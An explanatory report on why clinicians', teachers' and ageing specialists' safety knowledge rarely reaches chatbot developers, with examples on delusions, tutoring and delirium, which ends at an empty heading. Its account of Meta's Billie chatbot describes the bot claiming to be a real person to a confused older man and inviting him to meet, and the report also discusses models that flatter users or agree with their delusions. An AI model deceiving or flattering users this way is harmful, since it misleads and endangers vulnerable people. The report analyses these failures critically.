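# Why domain safety knowledge fails to reach AI development teams

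## What clinicians, teachers and specialists in ageing know, and where it can enter a model

AI chatbots, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, are programs that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. Companies build them for general use, and people discuss almost anything with them, including maths homework, a parent's sudden confusion, and a conviction that the neighbours are listening through the wall. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026), a proposal for assuring the safety of AI in healthcare, cites surveys in which around half of the users with an ongoing mental health condition turned to chatbots for help.

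Each of those requests involves work that some profession does every day. Psychiatrists, teachers and geriatricians (doctors who specialise in old age) have learned how the people they serve come to harm, often from seeing it happen. Domain safety knowledge is a profession's knowledge of these harms and how to prevent them. A domain expert has some of that knowledge, and has trained and practised in a field other than AI. Little of this knowledge reaches the teams that build chatbots. Finding out where it gets lost requires some understanding of what it looks like and how a company makes a model.

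### Three pieces of professional knowledge

StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, defines a delusion as a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence and does not fit the person's culture. Suppose a man says that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. Clinicians learn not to humour him or correct him, as most people would. Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019), a set of guidelines for helping someone who is losing touch with reality, advises the helper to acknowledge that the experience is real to the person "without confirming or denying" it. The helper might accept that the person hears voices, and add that "it's not like that for me". NSW Health's *How can I communicate with someone experiencing psychosis?* gives mental health workers in New South Wales much the same advice, but it refers them to the first-aid guidelines,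 so it adds little independent support.

Arguing with a patient about a delusion and going along with it both do damage. González-Rodríguez and Seeman (2020), in *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder*, a review of the clinical literature, call arguing about the truth of a delusion "always futile". According to StatPearls, going along with it confuses the patient's sense of reality and ends in distrust. Clinicians can instead respond to the patient's feelings. When a patient accuses a nurse of theft, González-Rodríguez and Seeman suggest sympathising with how terrible it is to lose something without agreeing that the nurse is a thief. Meanwhile, the clinician finds out how firm the belief is and whether the patient may act on it, because some people act on their delusions violently.

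The rule is less strict than its one-line version suggests. Clinicians can follow it without changing the subject, and psychiatrists sometimes do test a belief. In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded 14 such meetings at a hospital in Rome. In about two fifths of the passages on delusions, the psychiatrist questioned the belief or offered another explanation, and some patients became defensive. Cognitive behavioural therapy also has its own techniques for working on delusions. The evidence for the guidance is weaker than its confident tone implies. González-Rodríguez and Seeman concede that support for their recommendations comes only from individual patients and families, and they ask for proper trials.

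Teachers hold back answers because a pupil who is given the answer may learn nothing from it. The *Scaffolding framework*, a one-page guide for teaching assistants from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, sets out the order in which to offer help. The assistant first watches and gives the pupil time. If the pupil cannot go on, the assistant prompts ("What do you need to do first?"), and if that fails gives a clue, starting with a small one. Next the assistant models the step, and the pupil tries it straight afterwards. Giving the answer comes last and is for occasional use. The charity's longer guidance, *Deployment of Teaching Assistants*, by Whittaker, Mould and colleagues, describes an assistant who instead hands a pupil called Amy ready-made, numbered sentences to arrange into a paragraph. When her teacher discusses the work with her, Amy understands little of the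 words she has used. The harm doesn't show in the paragraph itself, which probably looks better than anything Amy would have written alone.

As a slogan, "hint before answer" also leaves out an exception. Prompts and clues can fail when the task calls for a skill the pupil has never met, and then the adult should demonstrate it. The phrase is shorthand for judging which level of help the pupil needs now.

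When an older person's condition changes, the speed of the change matters a lot. A daughter might write that her 84-year-old mother has been muddled and sleepy since Tuesday, and ask how families cope with dementia. A specialist in ageing would notice "since Tuesday" and consider delirium. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England, describes delirium as a disturbance of consciousness, thinking or perception that starts suddenly, usually over one or two days, and then fluctuates. Its delirium guideline (2010, updated 2023) directs staff in hospitals and care homes to look for changes within hours or days in people at risk, and to have a competent practitioner assess them with the 4AT, a short bedside test. If staff cannot tell delirium from dementia, NICE tells them to "manage the delirium first".

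That order makes sense because missing delirium is more dangerous than recognising dementia a few days late. The British Geriatrics Society's *CGA in Primary Care Settings* explains that delirium usually has a medical cause, such as an illness or the side effect of a drug. Doctors who find the cause can often reverse the delirium. People who develop delirium are also more likely to die. Dementia comes on gradually and lasts for months or years, so taking a few days to rule out delirium does the patient little harm. A person with dementia can also have delirium, so an earlier dementia diagnosis doesn't rule it out. Delirium is harder to recognise in its hypoactive form, which makes the person withdrawn and sleepy. Staff often miss it, and a daughter might well describe it as tiredness.

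In each of these cases, the reply that would please the user is the wrong one. The man with the radio wants an ally, the pupil wants the answer, and the daughter wants advice on dementia. Professional guidance records much of the reason they should get something else. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how small a clue to give a particular child or when a frightened man is ready to hear the word "doctor".

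### How a company builds and releases a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes how developers make one in stages that overlap and repeat. For this report's purposes, there are six entry points, or stages at which expert knowledge can change the result.

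In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and run it through the model for weeks or months. Whenever the model predicts the text badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about how people write, including about mental illness, homework and old age, but it has no settled way of answering a question.

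The company also writes a behaviour policy, which states how the model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's policy a "formal framework for model behavior". Williams and colleagues argue that companies' current policies are too general to produce sound clinical behaviour, even when they name the user's wellbeing as a goal. None includes an instruction, for instance, to withhold reassurance that would help an anxious person keep avoiding what they fear.

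Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. People write example replies, and training makes the model imitate those replies. Then people, or language models called model judges, grade the model's own replies, and training makes replies like the highly graded ones more likely. Graders often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a reply. In evaluation, staff run test conversations with the finished model and score its replies.

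Somebody then decides whether to release the model, to whom and when, and with what filters, crisis-line notices and other product features around it. After release, the company monitors complaints and usage and corrects what it can, usually with more fine-tuning. It may also run an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions of the product and compares their measured behaviour.

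Outsiders know little about how most companies do this work, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the middle column below gives only the usual division of labour.

| Entry point | Who normally does the work | What a domain expert could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Engineers, and data workers who clean and label text | Advice on which professional texts to add and which stigmatising material to filter out |
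| Behaviour policy | Policy and research staff | Rules specific enough to follow, with their reasons and exceptions |
| Fine-tuning | Researchers, paid graders, model judges | Ideal replies, and grades that reflect professional standards |
| Evaluation | Research and safety teams | Hard test cases, and a definition of failure |
| Release decision | Executives and product managers | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
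| Monitoring | Product, data and safety teams | An eye for slow harms, and a reason to go back and correct them |

Experts can influence the work in some rows of the table more than in others. Pretraining is expensive to repeat, and a few thousand pages of clinical text would be a tiny share of its data. A sentence in the policy is easy to change and can shape every later stage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians wrote ideal replies for the company, analysed and rated the model's replies, and gave high-level advice. These tasks all belong to the policy, fine-tuning and evaluation rows.

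### The delusion rule at each entry point

The man with the radio might type his story into a chatbot and ask how to make the neighbours stop. What would have to happen at each stage for him to get a reply that a good clinician would recognise as sound?

Clinical knowledge can achieve only modest results at pretraining. Williams and colleagues warn that the usual training text carries stigmatising attitudes towards conditions such as schizophrenia. A psychiatrist could help the data team filter some of that out and add sound clinical writing. The base model would then learn what a persecutory delusion looks like and how professionals advise responding to one, though nothing at this stage would make it follow that advice.

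The rule first needs exact wording in the policy. OpenAI says its policy tells the model to "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to distress, which covers half of what clinicians know. In a sample reply that OpenAI published with this wording, the model tells a user who fears that aircraft are stealing their thoughts that this is impossible. The reply does not affirm the delusion, but it denies it outright, which the first-aid guidelines advise against. A clinician might still defend the reply, because the user is panicking and begging for help, and the same guidelines suggest telling a paranoid person that you see no threat. But "I see no threat" describes only what the speaker perceives and does not dispute the other person's experience.

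An expert at this stage would write the missing half of the rule, which tells the model to respond to the fear without debating the belief, ask about safety, and encourage the person to see a doctor. The expert would also have to decide where the rule stops. Williams and colleagues want models to challenge distorted beliefs gently, which suits much of cognitive therapy but fits poorly with the first-aid advice on delusions, so someone has to write down when each applies. A person in the same room as the radio can naturally say "It's not like that for me," but a chatbot can't hear the radio, so someone who has talked to many frightened people needs to work out what it can truthfully say instead.

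Psychiatrists can also contribute during fine-tuning, by writing example replies and setting the grades. One candidate reply to the man takes his side and suggests ways to record the neighbours. A second explains, correctly and at length, why radios cannot do this. A third says that this sounds frightening and exhausting, neither accepts nor disputes the messages, and asks how he has been sleeping and whether he has thought of confronting anyone. A grader without clinical training could easily prefer the first for its warmth or the second for its accuracy. Psychiatrists would rank the third highest, and would do so across hundreds of variations, with a jealous husband or an insect infestation in place of the radio. The neutral reply also serves the man tolerably well whether or not his story is true, which matters because some neighbours do harass people and a chatbot cannot interview the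 family to find out.

The tests have to count both agreement and argument as failures. A test that counts only agreement as a failure would pass the lecture on radios. Test conversations also need to be long, because a model may pass on the first reply and fail on the thirtieth. Several clinicians should grade the same replies so that the team can measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent experts give the same reply the same grade. If they often differ, the score is less reliable than it looks.

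Then suppose the new model turns out to go along with delusions more often than the old one, while an A/B test shows that users like it better. Success means that someone explains to those in charge how going along with delusions would affect a person in psychosis, and that the company delays the release until it has fixed the problem. A company might also release the model gradually. For mental health, the priorities in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) include real-world trials with cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials, and clear internal processes for escalating concerns.

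After the model is released, the man may come back every night for a month. Williams and colleagues argue that some harms build up over weeks without any single reply that a filter would catch. They compare the oversight that models need to clinical supervision, in which another professional regularly reviews a therapist's work. Here, clinicians would look at how such conversations develop over many sessions, notice if the man's belief is hardening, and be able to report the problem to the people who write the policy and the tests.

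### Four conditions

For that to happen, the company has to ask an expert early enough for the answer to change the policy and the tests. A psychiatrist who sees the model a week before launch can report the lecture on radios but do little about it.

The expert then has to state the knowledge. Much of it is tacit, so a clinician who handles the man well may be able to say only that one "stays with the feeling". Elicitation, the work of getting experts to state what they know in a form developers can use, takes time and skill from both experts and developers.

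Developers next have to encode the knowledge without losing its point. "Neither confirm nor argue" can be reduced to "do not agree", and then to a rubric line that gives credit for a helpline number. Deskilling, which means using experts for narrow, repeatable tasks that require little of their knowledge, makes this more likely. A psychiatrist might, for example, spend the day ticking whether each reply mentions a doctor.

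Finally, the knowledge has to influence the company's release decisions, and whether it does depends on the expert's role. An embedded expert is a domain expert whom the company employs or who works there every day. An advisory council is a group of outside experts whom the company consults but need not obey. Neither has a decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a release, unless the company or the law grants one.

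All four conditions must hold at once, so a company can consult many clinicians in good faith and still release a model that argues with the man or agrees with him. Fixing one unmet condition may make no difference that users notice while another remains unmet. The following sections take the conditions in turn, starting with whom companies ask and when.

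## Who is consulted, and how late

Most figures on when developers consult experts come from medicine, and they mostly concern tools much narrower than a chatbot, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis or one that outlines the heart on a scan. Designers of these tools still have to decide what the tool is for, what data it will learn from and how they will know it works, so the figures give some idea of who takes part in such decisions.

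*Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) reviews 45 papers on AI, clinical work and user feedback published since the start of 2015, selected from about 7,800 records found in four research databases. In the 24 classed as design studies, the designers of a working tool reported what clinicians thought of it. In most of the rest, researchers asked clinicians about hypothetical tools or tools that others had built.

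According to the abstract, 19 of the 24 design studies (79%, though the paper prints 82%) consulted clinicians at later stages of the design. These 19 appear to be all but the five studies that sought clinicians' views throughout. The paper also mentions nine articles whose designers asked clinicians before designing anything, so some of the 19 may have asked early and then stopped. A clearer figure is the 12 of 24 studies that reported feedback only after the designers had finished.

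Even that count is biased in the field's favor, because Tulk Jesso and colleagues included only papers that reported some feedback from clinicians, which excluded any tool whose designers never spoke to one. It may also be biased the other way, because the reviewers think it likely that some teams consulted people but didn't report it. The review's other headline figure, 15 of 45, is the number of papers that reported on whether clinicians trust AI tools, not when they were consulted.

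For a newer survey, *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support*, Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues (2026) wrote to one senior clinician at each of 75 emergency departments in the UK and Ireland that treat children. In June and July 2024, 65 replied. Only eight had ever contributed to a project that used machine learning in emergency medicine, while 53 wanted to take part in research and development. Five of the eight were their department's lead for digital systems, so the clinicians who got involved were mostly those already closest to the technology. The survey doesn't show whether the others had turned down invitations or never received one. But the respondents were senior doctors in a research network, so ordinary ward staff have probably not taken part more often.

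When clinicians do take part, their work may end early. *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* (Yu, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of models that outline the heart's chambers and vessels on scans of people born with heart defects. These models learn from scans on which someone has already drawn the outlines, and the review found that clinicians' involvement often stops after this labelling. Clinicians evaluated the finished model in only two of the studies, which were also the only two to build clinical knowledge into the model's design.

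Ten of the 14 teams used public collections of scans that had already been labelled for another project, so a new team could train and publish a model without meeting a cardiologist. Five of the studies did not report who drew the outlines. In one of the others, 17 resident physicians drew them and radiologists at two levels of seniority checked them. In another, trained students of biomedical engineering or medical physics drew them, and someone with expertise in cardiac anatomy checked them.

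### Who counts as an expert, and for what

*What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) examines how machine-learning researchers use the word "expert". Díaz and Smith searched the titles in a large computer science bibliography for phrases such as "domain expert" and "expert knowledge", and found 112 papers that described building a system or part of one. In 51 of these they found no explicit definition of the expertise involved, and in 29 of the 51 they could not even guess at one from the details. In one paper, the "experts in biology" who evaluated the system were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

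When Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for expertise, it was usually a job (31 papers) or a degree or certificate (30). Length of experience came up in 20. These categories overlap, since most such jobs require a certificate. The difference between credentials and experience matters for safety knowledge that clinicians learn on the ward. A new graduate can recite the advice on delusions, but a clinician who has sat with many frightened patients is more likely to know when to depart from it.

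Díaz and Smith also recorded the stage at which experts took part. A paper can appear in more than one row.

| Stage of development | Papers in which experts took part |
|---|---|
| Deciding what the system should predict and how people should use it | 4 |
| Choosing which variables the model should consider | 4 |
| Other decisions about the algorithm | 15 |
| Building a formal store of knowledge, such as a map of causes | 20 |
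| Collecting or labelling data | 44 |
| Testing the system's accuracy | 15 |
| Other evaluation, such as trials with users | 26 |
| No direct part | 17 |

Experts were about eleven times as likely to help with the data as to help decide what the system was for. In 84 instances, they supplied data or explained established facts and had little say over the system's goals. Díaz and Smith connect this limited role to deskilling. Only four papers gave experts a role in designing the system. Most papers involved experts in a single phase, and only 18 involved them in more than one.

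The search covered only titles, so it favoured papers that emphasise expertise, yet many of them leave the term undefined. Some of the papers date from the 1990s, so the counts reflect a long-standing habit in the field better than they reflect recent practice.

### Language models and classrooms

Reviews of language models in mental health care mostly report how studies were done and who took part, rather than whether developers consulted clinicians. *ChatGPT Clinical Use in Mental Health Care* found 50 studies in which researchers typed in questions and assessed the replies, with no human participants. Ten studies recruited people to use ChatGPT, and six of those recruited patients. In 19 studies, researchers compared ChatGPT with mental health practitioners. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, which covers 55 papers on language models in the same field, classes 37 as tests of technical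 feasibility. Four measured effects on treatment, and only two of those included people with a diagnosis.

These figures show how rarely researchers test the models on the people who might come to harm, but they reveal little about who helps build the models. When a study compares ChatGPT's answers with a psychiatrist's, the psychiatrist takes part after OpenAI has trained and released the model. The psychiatrist's knowledge doesn't reach any of the six entry points unless OpenAI reads the paper and acts on it.

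Education provides more relevant counts. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 108 papers on educational software whose designers had set out to involve the people it was for. Teachers took part in 59% of the studies and students in 71%. But only 18% of the studies involved any of the people the software was for in planning and scoping the project, while 56% involved them in evaluating and refining the product. The review also distinguished people who influenced the design from those who only served as subjects, for instance by filling in a questionnaire that led to no reported change. Subjects outnumbered people with influence only in the evaluation phase. The sample was selected for its interest in participation, and the studies date from before most schools had encountered chatbots.

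More recent work on language technology suggests that even late contact with users can be rare. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) maps 421 studies of software that analyses students' written comments on their teaching. It classes seven as evaluated by intended users, 25 as piloted or deployed, and 17 as having measured an impact. Even if these groups don't overlap, they total 49 studies, fewer than one in eight. The review warns against extending the figures to educational language technology in general. EdTech Hub's *Teachers in the Lead Toolkit* (2026), a guide for people who build or buy AI for schools in poorer countries, claims that developers often build such tools without teachers, but gives no count.

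Companies seldom publish whom they consulted about their own products, or when. One exception is *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), Google's report on its AI tutor, LearnLM-Tutor. Of the 116 participants it lists, most (94) took part in workshops, while three took part in initial interviews, nine in co-design sessions and ten in user studies. Google clearly consulted people before it had finished the tutor, but these figures don't show how much any of them changed it.

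Published papers are also a poor sample of company practice because academics' careers depend on publishing, whereas a company may consult dozens of psychiatrists under confidentiality agreements, or none, and publish nothing either way. Tulk Jesso and colleagues could not report how many design teams included clinicians, because the papers did not consistently include this information. Even a clinician listed as an author might only have supplied the patient records and approved the final draft. In medical imaging, having experts on the team seems to have changed little. A researcher has to be there when a team makes a decision to see who influences it, which is why *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is based on twelve weeks inside a team building a teaching chatbot.

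### Why a late expert can change so little

Suppose a company builds a homework helper. It decides at the start that the product will answer pupils' questions, collects thousands of questions with good answers, and scores a reply as good if it is correct and complete. A teacher joins a month before launch. She notices that some explanations are too hard for nine-year-olds and that the tone is cold, and the developers fix both in a few days.

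Her main objection is that the helper gives the answer before the pupil has tried. To fix that, the company would have to change the task, write example replies that give only a clue, and replace the existing test, on which her version would score worse because it favors complete answers. Even if the developers respect her, they may have no practical way to do this before launch, so they are likely to act only on her comments about tone.

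An expert who arrives after the team has fixed the task, the data and the measure of success can comment only on superficial details, because each later decision depends on those choices. *Critical activities for successful implementation and adoption of AI in healthcare* therefore recommends involving practitioners while the team is still formulating the problem. They can then help define which patients the tool is for and what data it should learn from, and later help design its evaluation.

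Leonard and colleagues asked 65 emergency doctors where machine learning could help. Fifty-nine favoured support for the appropriate use of antibiotics, but only 16 favoured the diagnosis of mental health conditions, which came last. This may partly be because emergency departments manage the crisis and usually leave the diagnosis to others. A developer planning a mental health diagnostic tool for those departments would still want to know about this low support before collecting any data.

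*From bedside to bench* describes a similar failure in CanRisk, an online tool that predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. After its release, general practitioners reported that filling it in took longer than a typical appointment. A designer can tidy the form at that stage, but making it much shorter would presumably require a model that uses fewer facts about the patient. A general practitioner could have mentioned the time limit at the start of the project.

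The measure of success can also exclude the harm that experts most worry about. *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) reports interviews with 23 educators and staff at six education technology companies about harms from language models. The companies concentrated on faults visible in the model's output, such as false or offensive statements. The educators worried more about what happens between pupils, teachers and schools when they use the model. A test that grades single replies will not detect that a pupil has stopped thinking for herself, even if many teachers do the grading.

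Before building a lesson-planning tool, staff at Taleemabad, an organisation that builds teaching software in Pakistan, spent a month in schools, where they took registers, planned lessons and called parents. They had assumed that most teachers taught a single grade, but EdTech Hub reports that teachers were managing up to five at once. Planning for several grades became the central design problem. The staff also saw teachers improvising with WhatsApp and ChatGPT, which was one reason they built the tool inside WhatsApp. EdTech Hub supported the project and promotes this way of working, and no version was built without the month in schools for comparison. But it's hard to see how feedback on a finished single-grade planner could have produced the same tool.

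Consulting experts early has limits. Experts often give better comments on something they can try than on a description, and people's accounts of their own work can mislead. In all three school projects that EdTech Hub describes, teachers' survey answers differed from what they did. An early meeting can therefore produce a confident but wrong answer, which is a case for returning to experts repeatedly and watching people work.

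Late consultation does less harm with chatbots than with many clinical tools, because a company can keep correcting a chatbot after release. The clinical work that OpenAI described in 2025, for example, concerned a product it had launched in 2022. Lateness matters less when the company is willing to change the test as well as the replies. If it keeps a test that rewards complete answers or satisfied users, the next round of training may undo the expert's corrections. The reviews described above do not compare similar teams that consulted experts early and late, so the size of the effect is unknown. The case for early consultation rests on examples like these and on the way early choices limit later ones.

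### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known example is Google's model for detecting diabetic damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Treatment can often prevent blindness if someone finds the damage in time. In the Thai clinics that Google worked with, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The model could grade a photograph in minutes.

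Medical experts had already contributed a great deal to the system. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan et al., 2016) describes an early version trained on about 128,000 photographs, which a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees in the United States had graded. The system would score very well on any count of expert participation, although the experts' task was labelling.

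Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, studied the model's use in 11 clinics. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 eye photographs through the system, and it rejected 393, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes a clear photograph easier to take, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system also needed an internet connection. When the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

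Rejecting poor photographs is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, because the model makes fewer mistakes on the rest, but it meant that patients had to travel to a specialist at another site on another day. The nurses found this especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected picture. They knew how bright the rooms were and how far patients would have to travel, which an ophthalmologist grading photographs in the United States had no way of knowing. Tulk Jesso and colleagues looked at 24 design studies, including the Thai one, and found that 15 of the tools were intended for physicians and only four for nurses.

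Google's researchers deserve some credit for visiting the clinics, publishing what they saw, and acting on it. Under a revised procedure, an eye specialist reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone sent the patient elsewhere. This spared people unnecessary journeys, but it left the model's standard for an acceptable photograph unchanged and restored some of the specialist work the model was supposed to save. A team that had talked to the nurses before choosing its training pictures could have included more taken in bright rooms or set the threshold differently, though nobody can say how much that would have reduced the 21%.

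The failure was also unusually easy to notice, because every rejected photograph was recorded and annoyed a nurse. But when a chatbot mistakes a mother's sudden confusion for dementia, her daughter gets a fluent reply and may appear in the company's logs as a satisfied user.

The system has since improved, so the photographs rejected in 2018 and 2019 do not show what such models can do now. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists who read the same photographs, and raised false alarms about as often. In 2024 Google announced that partners in Thailand and India would use the model for six million screenings over ten years.

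Expectations of researchers have also changed. *From bedside to bench* welcomes TRIPOD+AI, an updated reporting guideline for clinical prediction models that stresses involving patients and the public. It adds that teams should consult a broader group than that, which in Thailand would have included the nurses operating the camera.

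## Why specialists in ageing are rarely asked

A company can leave out specialists in ageing without anyone deciding to. Besides geriatricians, these specialists include gerontologists, who study ageing more broadly, including how older people live and who looks after them. A team usually looks for such people when something suggests it lacks knowledge, such as missing data, a struggling test user or a lawsuit. If older people seldom appear in its data, user tests or lawsuits, the team may never notice that it needs advice. The evidence is good for some parts of this explanation and thin for others.

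### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, whom friends called Bue, was a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, tells his story from chat transcripts and interviews with his family. After a stroke in 2017, Bue could no longer concentrate well enough to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

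Bue spent many evenings on Facebook Messenger writing to friends in Thailand. There he came across Big sis Billie, a chatbot made by Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta had launched the original Billie in 2023 with the model Kendall Jenner, presenting it as a supportive older sister. It later dropped the Jenner version but kept a variant running. Bue's first message was the letter T, apparently a typo, and the chatbot flirted with him from then on. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. It replied that its feelings went "beyond just sisterly love" and suggested meeting.

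Bue repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where it lived, it gave him an address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March 2025 Bue, then 76, packed a suitcase. Linda suspected a scam. She put their daughter on the phone to him, took him on an errand and finally hid his phone. Their son called the police. They told Linda they couldn't stop Bue from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry a tracking device. That evening, while hurrying through the dark to catch a train, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. His family learned about Billie only when they looked through his phone the day after the fall.

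The conversation is about a thousand words long, and much of it would alarm a geriatrician. Bue mentions the stroke and the confusion himself, his typing is often garbled, and he keeps asking whether the other person exists. Meta did tell him that he was talking to an AI, through a notice at the top of the chat and a label reading "AI" in small type under the name. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name. The notice and the label work only if the user reads them, remembers them and believes them over a direct assurance to the contrary. A specialist in dementia could have told Meta, without seeing a transcript, that some users would do none of those things.

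One case doesn't show how often this happens. Bue was confused before he met Billie, and the fall killed him, but the chatbot gave him his reason for going out that night.

### What Meta's rules covered

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models. Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of another Reuters report, states that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the document. The article lists no clinical department among the approvers, although Meta may have consulted clinicians who had no part in the approval.

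Meta's rules let its chatbots have romantic or sensual conversations with children and give false medical information. Horwitz found nothing in them that stopped a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. The passages that Reuters reported do mention older people, but in the rules on violent images, which let Meta AI show even the elderly being punched or kicked.

Meta declined to comment on Bue's death. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said Meta had removed them. When Reuters published its findings, the company had not changed the provisions on romantic roleplay with adults or on false information. Four months after Bue died, Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real bar in Manhattan. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to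 block conversations with teens* describes later changes, which dealt with self-harm and romance in teenagers' chats.

Several American states, including New York and Maine, have passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not people. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Bue's chat already began with a notice, so such a rule might not have helped him much.

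### Older people in the data

Explanations of ageism (prejudice or discrimination based on age) in AI usually begin with data. The World Health Organization's policy brief *Ageism in artificial intelligence for health* (2022) warns that the data used for medical AI often exclude older people, who are probably the largest group of patients in many countries.

The most concrete evidence comes from the photographs researchers use to train software to judge a person's age from their face. *AI ageism* (Stypinska, 2022) lists several collections. One contains nobody over 69, another nobody over 70, and a third nobody over 77, although a fourth goes up to 116. The company Yoti trained its software on people aged 13 to 60, and the software made its largest errors on people in their fifties.

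The same thing is harder to establish for the text that language models learn from. *Helping the Helper* (2026), a study of older people seeking technical support, states that most AI models learn from the data of younger, digitally fluent people. However, its experiment tested whether carefully written instructions could help a model deal with the way older people describe a problem, not whether that claim is true. The instructions did help, which suggests that developers can fix some of the mismatch without new training data.

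*Digital Ageism* (Chu, Nyrup and colleagues, 2022) uses figures on internet use to reach a similar conclusion about data. It cites a survey of 17 European countries in which 52% of people aged 65 and over did not use the internet. The conclusion is only an inference, but a reasonable one, since people who are offline write little of the text that companies collect. Models also learn about old age from medical writing, most of which is not by older patients.

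Bias for or against older people is a separate problem. Chu and colleagues describe a test of software that rates sentences as positive or negative. The software was 66% more likely to rate a sentence as positive when it contained "young" than when the same sentence contained "old". It predates today's chatbots. *BiasLab* (2026) gave ten newer language models opposing statements about whether organisations gain more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers, mostly weakly. So not all models are biased against older people. But a model that favours older job applicants can still mistake delirium for dementia, which is the kind of error a geriatrician would catch.

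### "65 and over" as one group

Among people aged 80 to 84 in the same European survey, 92% did not use the internet. A single figure for everyone over 65 hides a difference that large. WHO argues that data on older people are often not broken down further because of a stereotype that later life is a single stage. The brief offers little evidence of how often developers make the mistake of treating older people as one group, but studies of health technology suggest that it's common.

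Murdock, Wu and Senteio (2026), in *Information and Communication Technologies for Chronic Disease Self-Management*, reviewed 19 studies of tools for people aged 65 and over, many of them simple apps or text-message reminders without AI. The review lists an average age for seven of the studies, and six of those averages are between 65 and 70. A tool that suits a 67-year-old with high blood pressure may not suit someone of 88 who has dementia and lives alone. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a review of 72 articles on software that talks with older people about their health, names the variety among older people as one of the main difficulties in designing for them.

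### Older people in design

A review by Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues (2026), *Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology*, found 15 studies in which older people helped design technology such as talking robots and fall detectors. Only three teams gave them a real share in the decisions. Most just interviewed them at the start or had them test a prototype.

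*Involving Older People With Frailty or Impairment in the Design Process* found a similar dip in the middle of projects. Of 22 studies, 14 involved older people in identifying needs and 15 in the final evaluation, but only six in developing the concept. These reviews included only studies that involved older people, so ordinary practice is probably worse. Murdock and colleagues' review did not have this requirement, and four of its 19 studies involved older people or their carers in design. Two of those four only asked them to test usability.

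People with dementia have the least influence. Even teams building technology for them mostly used them as testers or consulted someone on their behalf, according to Dharmansyah and colleagues. *The Importance of User Involvement*, an earlier review, notes that some projects admitted only active, healthy older people. A man in Bue's condition would have had little chance of taking part.

All these reviews count older people rather than specialists in ageing, and the two groups know different things. A healthy woman of 70 can explain that a voice assistant talks too fast, but she has probably not watched dozens of patients become confused overnight, as a geriatric nurse has. In its eight recommendations, WHO asks for older people on design teams, data teams and ethics committees, and for programmes involving several generations, but not for a geriatrician or gerontologist.

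The claim that few technology companies employ gerontologists is plausible, but the research on ageism supports it only indirectly. Stypinska cites a survey in which 76% of American technology workers said that ageism exists in their industry. In a British survey, technology workers said they first experienced ageism at an average age of 29, compared with 41 across the wider workforce. These figures suggest that the industry prefers young staff, but they don't show whether it lacks expertise in ageing. A 28-year-old geriatric nurse is likely to know more about delirium than a 60-year-old engineer.

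### Money, lawsuits and attention

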